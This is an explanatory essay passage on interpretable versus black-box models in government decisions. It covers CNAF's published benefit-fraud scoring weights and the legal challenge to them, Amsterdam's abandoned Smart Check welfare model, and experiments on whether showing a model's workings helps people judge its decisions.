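Danish university admissions show how many people a small difference can affect. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) trained models on students from 2006 to 2016 to predict who would complete a degree, then tested them on students from 2017. Because Denmark had decided to cut university places by about 10 percent, they asked which 4,025 of the admitted students each method would have turned away, and how many of those had graduated.

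| Method | AUC | Graduates turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Current ranking, by grade average or human assessment | – | 2,281 |
| Logistic regression | 0.685 | 1,904 |
| Boosted trees | 0.685 | 1,890 |
| Transformer | 0.696 | 1,768 |

The transformer, a neural network of the type used in language models, read each student's grades in sequence. Its AUC was only 0.011 higher than that of logistic regression, yet it would have turned away 136 fewer graduates. Nielsen and colleagues value this difference at about $31 million a year for the government. Logistic regression would have turned away 377 fewer graduates than the current ranking, which is almost three quarters of the transformer's total improvement. Nielsen and colleagues think a logistic regression could meet the EU's rules for high-risk systems and are unsure whether a transformer could. However, their logistic regression had far more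 weights than anyone could keep in mind, unlike a points card, because its inputs included the student's average grade in each course.

The results are different when an office is searching for something rare. Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 files, 1,000 of which contain an overpayment, and enough staff to check 1,000 files. Suppose also that the scores of files with and without an overpayment follow two bell curves of the same width. A model with an AUC of 0.70 would then find about 260 overpayments and wrongly select about 740 people. A model with an AUC of 0.72 would find about 280 and wrongly select about 720.

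The more accurate model would spare 20 people a pointless investigation, and if the models were otherwise equal, the office should use it. But if that model is a black box, the other 720 people would face an investigation because of a result they can't follow.

AUC is also an imperfect way to choose a model, because it measures the whole ranking and the office acts only on the top of it. In the King County data, logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC than XGBoost (0.85 against 0.84) but lower precision among the homes that assessors would inspect. An office should compare models' precision at the number of checks it will make.

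Rudin has suggested two rules for important decisions. The stricter one would forbid a black box wherever a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule suits evidence this varied because it requires someone to measure the gap in accuracy before the public has to accept it. A benefits office could write this rule into a purchasing contract and ask the seller how many people each model would wrongly select in 1,000 checks.

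## Does publishing a readable model make it fair?

Publishing a readable model lets people see which facts count against them and dispute the use of those facts, but it doesn't make the model fair. The French family benefits fund, CNAF, published such a model in January 2026 after years of refusing. 25 organizations have asked a court to ban its scoring because the checks fall heavily on people with little money. Amsterdam built a readable model for a similar purpose, corrected a bias in it, and dropped it after a pilot.

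### From refusal to publication

CNAF's local offices pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Every month a program scores each household for the risk of an overpayment, and inspectors use the scores to choose files to check. In 2022 La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights association, asked for the program's source code. The association's legal officer, Bastien Le Querrec, says in Viva Magazine's *La Quadrature du Net dénonce l'algorithme de la CNAF* that CNAF refused, arguing that disclosure would hamper the fight against fraud. That December, the commission that reviews such refusals advised that CNAF could keep the current version secret but had to release old ones. In 2023 CNAF handed over two, from about 2010 and 2014, after blacking out some criteria that it still used.

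La Quadrature du Net ran this outdated code on simulated households and found that scores rose as signs of poverty accumulated. In October 2024, 15 organizations filed La Quadrature du Net's *Application instituting proceedings* (2024) with the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. CNAF was by then using a model from 2018, but the organizations could quote only the weights of its predecessors.

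On January 15, 2026, CNAF published the code and weights of a new model that its offices had just started to use. Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026) describes this as a first for the fund, and CNAF presented the model as the first concrete result of its policy of ethics and transparency. But according to La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations*, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its current code five days later, in a court filing that did not mention the publication. The *Mémoire*, dated January 30, goes through the new weights one by one, which the plaintiffs could not have done before the publication. They were still waiting for the 2018 weights, which are now also on CNAF's website.

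### A calculation from the 2018 table

The 2018 model is a logistic regression with about 40 inputs. CNAF's *Modèle DMDE 2018* lists the odds ratio for each possible value of each input. The odds ratio is 1.7 for lone parents compared with couples with children, and 1.6 for a change in the number of dependent children in the past six months.

Suppose that a couple with children and no such change has a 5 percent risk. This figure is an assumption, because the table doesn't give the model's starting value. A lone parent with a recent change and an otherwise identical file then has the following risk:

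odds for the couple = 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

odds for the lone parent = 0.0526 × 1.7 × 1.6 = 0.0526 × 2.72 = 0.143

probability = 0.143 / 1.143 = 12.5 percent

Nationality was also an input. If the lone parent comes from outside the European Union, another factor of 1.6 raises the risk to 18.6 percent. This is the clearest example of what publication can expose, because no one could have told from the score alone that nationality added six percentage points.

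CNAF confuses odds with probability in its own explanation of the table, describing an odds ratio of 1.6 as a probability 1.6 times as high. For a household that starts at a probability of 40 percent, reading an odds ratio of 2.72 this way would give an impossible 109 percent. The correct figure is 64 percent.

The table also shows that 18.7 percent of lone parents and 6.6 percent of couples with children had the kind of overpayment the model predicts. Comparing the odds directly gives a ratio of 3.3, about twice the published 1.7. The rest of the difference comes from other inputs that also differ between the two groups, such as income and benefits. Deleting the lone-parent input would therefore leave much of the difference in scores, as the new model shows.

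### What the 2026 model predicts

Like the old model, the new one targets overpayments that total at least 600 euros and last at least six months. CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026) explains that the fund is looking for mistakes in declarations, deliberate or not. In 2024, only 7 percent of the checks prompted by the scores ended in a finding of fraud.

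The model's target leaves out underpayments. CNAF estimates that 10 percent of underpayments remain uncorrected after two years, compared with 60 percent of overpayments. Inspectors still correct any underpayments they find, but the model doesn't direct them to households the state owes money.

The fixed threshold of 600 euros in errors over six months, or 100 euros a month, is easier to reach for households that receive larger benefits. A household that receives 150 euros a month meets it only if two thirds of its benefits are wrong, whereas for a household that receives 1,400 euros, an error of 7 percent is enough. CNAF acknowledges that larger benefits automatically raise the risk. Because the largest benefits often go to families with low incomes, the choice of target steers checks toward them before training begins. A target based on the percentage of benefits paid in error would probably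 select different households, though it might recover less money. CNAF has not measured how even a higher threshold, such as 1,000 euros, would change the results, because it would have to build another complete model, according to its *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025).

The training data are a strength of the model. CNAF checks 6,000 randomly chosen files each year, and it trained the model on the 12,000 from 2022 and 2023. Eighteen percent of these were in the target. Because the sample is random, the model was not trained on households picked because inspectors already suspected them. CNAF also keeps the weights fixed for several years instead of updating them with the results of the checks, so the model's past selections can't reinforce its later ones.

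CNAF kept a sensitive input only if benefit law could explain its connection with overpayments. It excluded sex and address because no benefit rule would justify them. It also excluded nationality, although some rules do depend on it, because it considered nationality especially sensitive. It removed earlier checks and disputes, along with nearly all data on behavior, such as phone calls and website visits. Disability benefits passed the legal test but were then dropped during statistical selection. Children's ages stayed in because entitlement to several benefits ends at a certain age.

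### Two sub-models until 2027

In March 2025, after a trial in five offices, France began automatically filling in claimants' quarterly income declarations with data from employers and other agencies. This removes many mistakes, so CNAF built one sub-model with 17 inputs for the months before the change and another with 11 inputs for the months after it. The table shows some of their odds ratios.

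| Situation | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| In-work benefit above 250 euros a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| All benefits together above 1,400 euros a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Child over 19 in the household | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Moved on or off minimum income at least twice in two years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Repeatedly corrected the prefilled income downward | not used | 2.9 |
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |
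| File managed by a guardian | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A check normally covers the past 24 months, and the final score is the average of the two sub-models' scores, weighted by the number of months each covers. In September 2026, for most households, 6 of those months fell before the change and 18 after it. With invented scores of 0.40 and 0.20, the final score would be (6 × 0.40 + 18 × 0.20) / 24 = 0.25. The first sub-model drops out in March 2027, when all 24 months will be after the change.

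The second sub-model has a weakness that readers can't see in its weights. Its training files date from before the change, so CNAF had to use payroll records to estimate which mistakes prefilling would have prevented. In its minutes, the working group called the result a transitional model.

One of its inputs multiplies a household's odds by 2.9 if the household has lowered its prefilled income in at least two declarations, by more than 150 euros a month on average, and CNAF's partners have not reviewed the corrections. This raises a risk of 10 percent to 24 percent. Most corrections are wrong, according to CNAF's *Séance du comité d’éthique sur les usages des données* (2025), but CNAF told the committee that the prefilled data can also contain errors, usually because information arrives late. A person who rightly corrects such an error twice is therefore more likely to be checked. CNAF (2026)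 reported a year after the reform that households accept 96 percent of declarations unchanged, so only a small minority are in this position. CNAF could remove the problem by reviewing these corrections before it calculates the scores.

Another input has a misleading name. CNAF's diagram of the model lists "maintenance payments" among the facts that raise the risk, but the odds ratio is 1.9 both for households that declared such payments and for those that declared none. Only households that never had to answer the question get 1. Half of the sample answered "no", so the input probably marks people who file quarterly income declarations, most of whom have no connection with maintenance. In their brief, the plaintiffs treat the input as discrimination based on family situation. A better label might have avoided that dispute, but it would have led to another, because the people who file these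 declarations mostly have low incomes.

### Why lone parents still have high scores

The new model no longer has an input for lone parents. Lone parents made up 43 percent of the highest-scoring 5 percent of households under the 2018 model. According to the working group's minutes, their share is still 43 percent under the first new sub-model and 40 percent under the second.

For example, a lone mother with a low-paid job might receive 700 euros a month in benefits, including 260 euros of in-work benefit. In the first sub-model, the in-work benefit has an odds ratio of 2.7, the total amount 1.5 and the so-called maintenance input 1.9. Together they multiply her odds by 7.7. If her risk would otherwise be 5 percent, they raise it to 29 percent, although none of these inputs records whether she lives with a partner.

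CNAF's statistics department studied which groups the models select and gave the results to the ethics committee in October 2025. Some of the plaintiffs sit on that committee, and they put the study before the court. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* quotes these figures for the 2018 model:

| Group | Share of all households | Share of the top 5% of scores | Share of score-based checks in 2024 |
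|---|---|---|---|
| Receive minimum income | 13% | 49% | 51% |
| Receive in-work benefit | 33% | 56% | 56% |
| Lone parents | 16% | 43% | 49% |
| Lone mothers | 14% | 40% | 45% |
| One adult, of foreign nationality | 8% | 21% | 23% |

According to the brief, almost all of these imbalances persist in the new model. The committee's minutes also show little difference between the two models for most benefits and groups. CNAF later told the court that the study, which its own department had produced, was not reliable or significant, but CNAF's published minutes give the same 43 percent for lone parents.

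The table and CNAF's figure of 166,000 score-based checks in 2024 imply that about one in 27 lone-parent households had such a check that year, compared with one in 137 other households, so lone parents were about five times as likely to be checked. Lone parents do have more overpayments. In the random sample, 31 percent of them had one large and long-lasting enough to be in the target, compared with 18 percent of all households and, by my calculation, 15 or 16 percent of the others.

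Lone parents are twice as likely to have a serious overpayment but five times as likely to face a check. The gap arises because inspectors start at the top of the list, where households have several risk factors at once, and stop long before the middle. The working group expected lone parents to make up about half of the checks if the offices examined 1 percent of households, and 40 to 43 percent if they examined 5 percent. With random checks, the share would be 16 percent. How unequal the checks are therefore depends on the number of checks as well as the weights, and that number can change from year to year without any change to the code.

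The scores accounted for 46 percent of home visits, in which an inspector may look through a household's papers and question the neighbors. CNAF points out that the scores lead to fewer than 1 percent of all its checks, but 92 percent of the 31.5 million checks in 2024 were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies. These corrections are far less intrusive than home visits.

### Several meanings of "fair"

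A member of the ethics committee observed that no algorithm can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, so somebody has to choose which ones to meet. CNAF's figures for lone parents show why. In 1,000 typical households, about 160 are headed by lone parents, and 50 of those have a serious overpayment. About 130 of the other 840 have one.

Suppose an office can check 100 of these households. If it picks them at random, every household has a 10 percent chance of being checked, and the office finds about 18 overpayments. It could instead divide the checks between the two groups in proportion to their overpayments, and pick at random within each group. Lone parents account for 28 percent of the overpayments, so they would get 28 percent of the checks. The office would find about 20 overpayments, but a lone parent with a correct file would be twice as likely to be checked as anyone else with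 a correct file.

Both rules are easy to read, and each is fair in one sense and unfair in another. CNAF's ranking follows a third principle, checking the highest individual risks first. This should find the most overpayments per check if the scores are accurate, but it also concentrates checks most heavily on lone parents. Readers can work out these consequences from the published weights, but the weights can't show how many extra checks on lone parents a recovered overpayment is worth.

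### The dispute over discrimination

The legal argument concerns direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Such a rule is lawful only if it serves a legitimate aim by necessary and appropriate means. A French law of 2008 protects people from discrimination based on sex, family situation, disability and particular vulnerability due to their economic situation, among other characteristics. An input such as the amount of in-work benefit can therefore be a legal problem even though everybody can read it and it predicts well.

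The plaintiffs allege indirect discrimination in who gets the highest scores and who gets checked, and direct discrimination in every input that reflects a protected characteristic and has an odds ratio above 1. CNAF replies that it needs the same facts to calculate benefits. The plaintiffs object that using someone's low income to grant a benefit helps that person, while using it to select them for inspection does not.

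The plaintiffs' distinction is sound, but their charge of direct discrimination would cover almost any model that predicts errors in means-tested benefits, because those benefits depend on income and the model would use economic inputs in some form. CNAF says the only alternative is to select files at random. The plaintiffs would accept random checks and also suggest that officials could look for known patterns of serious fraud.

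In October 2025, the Défenseur des droits, the French rights ombudsman, gave the court an opinion on indirect discrimination. According to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, the ombudsman found that CNAF's checks appear to fall too heavily on the poorest and that a presumption of indirect discrimination seems established. If the court agrees, CNAF has to justify the difference in treatment. In their December brief, the plaintiffs quote a passage in which the ombudsman accepts that managing public money well and fighting fraud are legitimate aims, but concludes that CNAF has not shown its checks to be a necessary and appropriate means. (The plaintiffs later claim in the same brief that the ombudsman found no legitimate aim, which the quoted passage contradicts.) The opinion predates the new model, but the ombudsman returned to the subject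 in an April 2026 report on benefit fraud and described CNAF's justification as approximate (Défenseur des droits, 2026).

CNAF argues that it has too few inspectors to do without targeting, and that its method is appropriate because it is explainable, rests on representative data and went through an ethical review. It adds that the model selects fewer households with no income than random selection would, since they have less income to declare wrongly. CNAF also told its committee that "over-representation" is a statistical finding, not a value judgment. That is a fair correction to La Quadrature du Net (2026), which writes that the internal study recognized discriminatory effects. The study measured how often each group appears, and it is for the court to decide whether the differences are unlawful.

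But explaining how the model works does not justify the differences. To answer the ombudsman, CNAF would have to show how many more serious overpayments its model finds than a fairer alternative would. Random checks find one in 18 percent of files. The case for the new model would be strong if its rate were 60 percent and weak if it were 25 percent. The new model did better than the old one in tests between April and July 2025, but the minutes give no figures and no other comparison. CNAF plans to compare the model's results with those of random selection and of checking the households that receive the most money, and these comparisons would help a court more than the source code does.

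La Quadrature du Net expected a public hearing in spring 2026 and wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case (number 498440) to the Court of Justice of the European Union. No ruling in the case was known as of early December 2026.

### What the published code leaves out

The code can't show how inspectors use the scores, which can affect whether Article 22 of the EU's data protection law applies. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself count as such a decision if others rely heavily on the score.

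CNAF argues that its inspectors decide for themselves, since 37 percent of households with scores of 0.9 or more had no check within 12 months. The plaintiffs use the same data to argue the opposite, because the share of households checked rises from 28 percent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 percent for scores above 0.9. The 37 percent figure also appears in the working group's minutes, but according to the same minutes, inspectors check almost all households with the highest 1 percent of scores. Both can be true only if clearly more than 1 percent of households score 0.9 or higher. A high place on the list may also affect the check itself, since the sociologist Vincent Dubois, in a study that CNAF commissioned and the plaintiffs quote, found that inspectors tend to presume fraud when a household has been selected.

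The training data also remain closed. Clubic's *Oui, la CAF a ouvert son algorithme, mais la transparence s'arrête là* (2026) reports La Quadrature du Net's complaint that nobody can check for social bias without them. The complaint is only partly justified, because CNAF has published each category's share of the sample and the proportion of its files that are in the target, which is more than agencies usually disclose. The sample is also random, so it lacks the most common source of bias in such data.

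Outsiders still cannot check whether the inspectors who examined the random files were equally strict with everyone. If they searched the files of people on minimum income more thoroughly, the model treats that difference in scrutiny as a difference in risk. Outsiders also cannot check how precise the weights are, because CNAF publishes no margins of error. Only about 1 percent of the sample, some 120 files, had a recent change in self-employment, for which the published odds ratio is 1.8. A rough calculation puts the plausible range at 1.3 to 2.6 or wider. CNAF could publish margins of error without releasing anyone's data, and it could let independent researchers study the files under strict confidentiality.

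CNAF does not tell households their own scores, so a mother under inspection can see how the model works in general but not how it scored her.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam checked its welfare model, Smart Check, for bias before putting it into regular use. The model was meant to select new welfare applications for investigation. The city hoped it would lead to fewer investigations than caseworkers' own choices did and treat applicants more equally. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project and published their findings in 2025, including in MIT Technology Review's *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*.

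Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit applications. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. They consulted outside experts and a council that represents welfare recipients. The council opposed the project. The city later gave the journalists several versions of the model so they could test it themselves.

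Unlike CNAF, Amsterdam trained its model on past investigations of people officials had selected. Its main test compared how often the model wrongly flagged applicants from different groups. The first version wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones, even though nationality was not an input.

The city corrected this by reweighting the training data. Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on past cases, and normally every case counts equally. Amsterdam gave less weight to cases in which investigators had found fault with people of non-Western background, and more to similar cases involving people of Western background. In tests afterward, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants about equally often.

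In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications, and the bias reversed. Smart Check now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often than others. It also selected more people for investigation than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the applications that deserved it. The city had wanted fewer and fairer investigations, so it ended the project.

Readability helped in Amsterdam because designers and journalists could see every input and follow its effect on a score. But the curves of an explainable boosting machine don't show how often each group will be wrongly flagged, since that also depends on who applies. The new applicants may have differed from the people in the old investigations, and a correction that balanced the groups in one population might not balance them in another. The city discovered the problem only because it ran a live trial, which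 it was prepared to stop, and recorded the results by group.

CNAF plans to monitor its new model for nine groups or characteristics, including sex, nationality and disability, mainly by measuring each group's share of the checks. Unlike Amsterdam's test, this doesn't show how many people in each group are checked although their files are correct. CNAF already has the data for Amsterdam's test from its yearly random checks, which show who was overpaid, whatever their score. Two years of these checks would include about 600 files with scores in the top 5 percent, enough to estimate roughly how often the model selects lone parents with correct files compared with everyone else with correct files.

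## Do people judge decisions better when they see the workings?

People who see the workings of a simple model are better at predicting its results, but in several experiments they were worse at noticing its large mistakes. Explanations also tend to raise trust in a decision, but more trust doesn't mean the decision is right. The main reason to show claimants the workings is to help them get wrong decisions corrected, though researchers have hardly studied whether seeing the workings helps.

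### The apartment experiments

The most thorough test is by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they hired online to estimate the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with the help of a model. One version of the model used two inputs:

price = starting value + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

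A second version added six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. Everybody saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two versions gave the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment. The groups therefore differed only in how much of the model they could see.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others went through 12 more. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the sale price. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high. The researchers invented one of these, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula adds $700,000 for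 the second and third bathrooms and doesn't lower the price to reflect that only one person or couple is likely to live there.

People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on the ordinary apartments, they followed it no more closely than people given the eight-input model with hidden weights. They would have done better to follow it, because it was more accurate than they were. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than people who did not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave nearly the same results.

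Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest the participants suffered from information overload. Someone reading weights and multiplying them may not notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. Another possible cause is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. People who could see the formula guessed the model's inflated price quite accurately, and that guess was on the screen when they gave their own estimate.

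The later experiments help to separate these causes. In the third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and could then revise them. Those who saw the weights were now no worse at correcting the mistakes. In the fourth, with 800 people, the researchers no longer asked anyone to guess the model's prediction. Those who saw the weights still did worse, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. For half of the participants, a red message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms. The message improved the estimates, and among the people who received it, seeing the weights made no significant difference.

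This fits the overload explanation but doesn't prove it. If the amount of information were the only problem, the mistakes should have been much harder to spot with eight visible weights than with two, and the researchers saw no strong effect like that. Before the first experiment, they had also considered that people may follow a model more readily once they understand how it reaches its results. A formula that accounts for every dollar may make even a silly price look justified.

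Similarly, most of the law students who were willing to certify Catala code with a reversed comparison missed the error, though it was in front of them. But visible weights did help Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues find the fault in the apartment model. They noticed the large weight on bathrooms and used it to choose apartments that the model would overprice, which they write would have been harder with a black box. An auditor who looks for faults before the model goes into use is in the researchers' position, while a caseworker with forty files to get through is more like the study's participants.

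The experiments also tested only the effect of showing a system's logic, not the effect of showing its data. Every participant could see the data, and all the data were correct, so nobody had to spot a wrong input, as Glenn Rodríguez did. People can spot such errors from knowledge of their own lives, without any skill with formulas.

The way an agency presents the workings matters too. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, found that people overrelied on an AI system less often when its explanation used highlights than when it used written text, which takes longer to check. An agency could also let people experiment with the system. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts and laypeople could change the concepts in a concept bottleneck model and see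 how the result changed. Laypeople with an accurate model mostly used this to explore how it worked, while those with an inaccurate model intervened more often. The experts intervened less over time, which the researchers attribute mainly to a growing understanding of the model, though they can't entirely rule out that people lost interest.

### Caseworkers with real cases

Officials who know their field may behave differently from laypeople guessing apartment prices. Wan, Belo and colleagues tested explanations with 156 counselors at a public employment service in the European Union. A black-box model rated each newly unemployed person's risk of still being out of work after a year, and the counselor could accept or change the rating. Counselors in three job centers saw only the rating and the risk score. Those in three others also saw the six inputs that contributed most to the rating,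 as estimated by SHAP.

The researchers concluded from how counselors in the second group changed ratings that these counselors expected college graduates to find work sooner, whereas the model associated a degree with a higher risk. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) examines 5,728 cases that the model rated as high risk. Counselors who saw an explanation that did not mention college education were 3.5 percentage points less accurate than those who saw no explanation. When the explanation did mention it, the gap grew by another 10 points, mostly because of cases where counselors overruled the model. The researchers think the surprising input drew attention away from the rest of the file. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022), reports that counselors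 felt more confident when the explanation listed inputs they already believed in.

With only six job centers, some of the gap could come from differences between the centers. A readable model would not solve the problem, because a points card with a line for "college degree" would have provoked the same disagreement. Wan and colleagues recommend telling staff why a model might contain such a pattern, and showing them afterwards whether they or the model turned out to be right. The counselors in the experiment never got that feedback.

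The best results so far come from a trial of risk scores that nobody explained. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied teams of child-protection workers in a large Colorado county, who decide each morning which reported families to visit. For a random half of the families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being placed in foster care within two years. The trial covered 4,681 children and ran for 17 months. Children in the group with scores later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams sent out no more investigators than before. On a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit, the improvement was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046), so a second trial would be useful.

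The model is a logistic regression with several hundred possible inputs. The full list is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps secret which ones the final model uses. But the workers knew what kinds of data went in, what the score predicted, and that it left out the allegation they were discussing. Their training had included the example of a child with no history, and so probably a low score, whose case they would have to investigate by law because the caller described sexual abuse. Notes from the meetings suggest that the score saved teams some work searching old records, and that they talked more about recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with scores did better than the model would have done alone.

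*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion about people who could overrule an algorithm. It examined 130,705 decisions made in 2022 by 892 caseworkers at the Swedish employment service, which uses an algorithm to recommend which jobseekers should get extra help and which should look for work on their own. The caseworkers could correct the inputs and run the program again, but they saw only the recommendation and not the score behind it. Rambjer could compare caseworkers fairly because the booking system assigned jobseekers to them more or less at random. Among the people the caseworkers left to search alone, the share who found a job was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been if the caseworkers had followed the algorithm, so they gave less of the help to the people who needed it most. Only about a fifth of the caseworkers beat the algorithm,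 even though it was right only 68 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for random classification.

The Colorado workers also decided in groups, had special training, and held information that the model lacked, so the comparison doesn't show that the Swedish caseworkers failed because they could not see the score. Rambjer also finds signs that the Swedish caseworkers were pursuing other goals, so their decisions may not have been failed predictions.

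Officials can also understand a prediction but use it in a way that wasn't intended. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, 86 caseworkers first wrote down how long they expected each new jobseeker to be unemployed. For a random half of the 3,183 jobseekers, they then saw an algorithm's prediction. The canton wanted them to spend more time on people with poor prospects. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026), which uses data from 2013 and 2014, reports that the caseworkers learned from the predictions but put more effort into the people who were expected to find work quickly, for instance by inviting them to a second meeting sooner. Arni and Körtner's explanation is that caseworkers want to avoid blame. If someone predicted to find work within three months is still unemployed after six, a supervisor may ask what the caseworker did wrong.

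The Fribourg caseworkers made their own estimate first, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recommend. So this precaution may help people notice a model's mistakes, but it doesn't change their reasons for acting as they do. Some people even prefer not to see the workings. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes a loan experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants could ask why an AI system considered one borrower riskier than another. The answer might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Many chose not to ask, especially when their bonus depended on the borrower repaying the loan.

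None of these field trials compared a readable model with a black box that made the same predictions. An agency that wants to know whether a points card improves its caseworkers' decisions will have to run that comparison itself.

### Trust

Researchers in public administration have concentrated on trust, which is easier to measure than good judgment. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, tested two kinds of openness separately. An algorithm is accessible if outsiders can obtain it, and explainable if people can learn how it reached its result. Participants read about either an invented visa refusal, where the official has little discretion, or an invented suspicion of welfare fraud, where the official has a lot.

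The explanation raised trust more than access did. It raised trust in the algorithm and, to some extent, in the human official. The effects differed between the two decisions, so a result about visas may not hold for fraud. A 2025 replication by Fang and colleagues also found that explanations increased trust, but this time access mattered too. FORRT's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

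These results support publishing more than source code. Despite its faults, CNAF's table of odds ratios is probably more useful to most claimants than the program it belongs to. But more trust is good only if the system deserves it, and people seem to trust rather freely. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) tested different explanations of a police system's recommendations, and all of them increased trust. The researchers suggest that people may appreciate the government's effort, whatever the explanation contains. In a second experiment, with 1,005 people, some participants also learned what they could do to get the outcome they wanted. *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of the experiments, calls the effect of this addition "limited but real".

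If almost any explanation raises trust, an agency could get people to trust a bad model by adding a friendly paragraph about it. Surveys of trust are therefore a poor way to choose between explanations. A better way would be to show people both correct and wrong decisions and choose the explanation that helps them tell the two apart.

### What people want to know

When the British research firm BritainThinks asked people what they wanted to know about public bodies' use of algorithms, weights and formulas came last. Its study for a government advisory body, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), brought 36 people together online over four weeks to discuss algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and 32 stayed to the end. Hardly any had known that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that set school-leavers' exam grades in 2020.

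By the end, the participants had designed two layers of information. Everyone affected would get the first without asking, and it would cover what the algorithm does, why the agency uses it, and whom to contact with a question. The second would be on a website for anyone who wanted it. It would add the data, the role of humans, the risks, the companies involved and, at the bottom of the list, the technical details. The participants did not expect to read much of this unless something went wrong, but they wanted all of it to be public, partly so that journalists and researchers could examine it for them.

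With so few people, the exact order of the list means little. The general idea still seems sensible, because someone whose benefit arrives on time has no reason to study a formula. It also means that website visits are a bad test of whether publication is worthwhile, since the page may matter to only one claimant in a thousand who may need it badly.

France has tried a similar arrangement by text message. French agencies must tell people when an algorithm helped make a decision about them, but the legal notices were too long and expensive to send to a phone. Open Government Partnership's *The Open Algorithms Network is Back!* describes how the government's digital directorate worked with specialists in behavioral science and plain language on a short message with a link to a fuller version. The article gives no figures on how many people opened the link, understood the notice or contested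 a decision. According to the article, the government discloses when, why and how it used the system, but not the specific criteria for the decision. Recipients therefore learn that they can object without learning which fact about them might be wrong.

### Something a person can do

Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025), in *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, argue that most work on transparency produces technical documents that ordinary people can't use. They call transparency meaningful only if an agency can produce it, it connects with people's lives, and it gives them some way to act. They draw on the accounting scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. An organization that publishes all its files is still only nominally transparent if nobody outside it can use them.

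By this standard, a household gets rather little from being able to download CNAF's code if it can't find out its own score. The Canadian visa system has a similar gap. Das and colleagues (2026) compared the government's official assessment of the program that sorts visitor-visa applications with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The assessment emphasizes transparency and safeguards, but the applicants found the decisions opaque and often turned to each other to work out what was happening to their files.

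Information can be valuable even to people who can't act on it directly. The British participants wanted journalists to read what they would not read themselves, and La Quadrature du Net, not an individual claimant, challenged CNAF's weights in court. But somebody has to be able to act on the information, and when the mistake is in a single file, that is usually the person concerned.

Court cases offer some evidence that access helps. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists disputes over government benefits and records how much of the evidence about each system came out. Challengers in Idaho and Arkansas got full access in cases about Medicaid, the American health program for people with low incomes, and they succeeded. Challengers to Indiana's automated welfare system got no access and failed. But California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits although nobody had seen inside the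 system. Access may also be partly a result of success. In Australia, the full story of Robodebt, a program that sent out unlawful debt notices, came out through a royal commission that the government set up when the scandal was already enormous.

The experiments can't settle the question, because most use volunteers and invented cases. A participant who reads about a refused visa has lost nothing, doesn't know the applicant's real income, and can't phone anyone to have it corrected. The field trials involve real cases, but they measure what officials do, not what claimants do. An agency could fill this gap quite cheaply by adding the inputs and steps in the person's own case to half of its refusal letters. It could then count how many wrong inputs each group of recipients reports and how many decisions change as a result.

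## When may a government keep its code or criteria secret?

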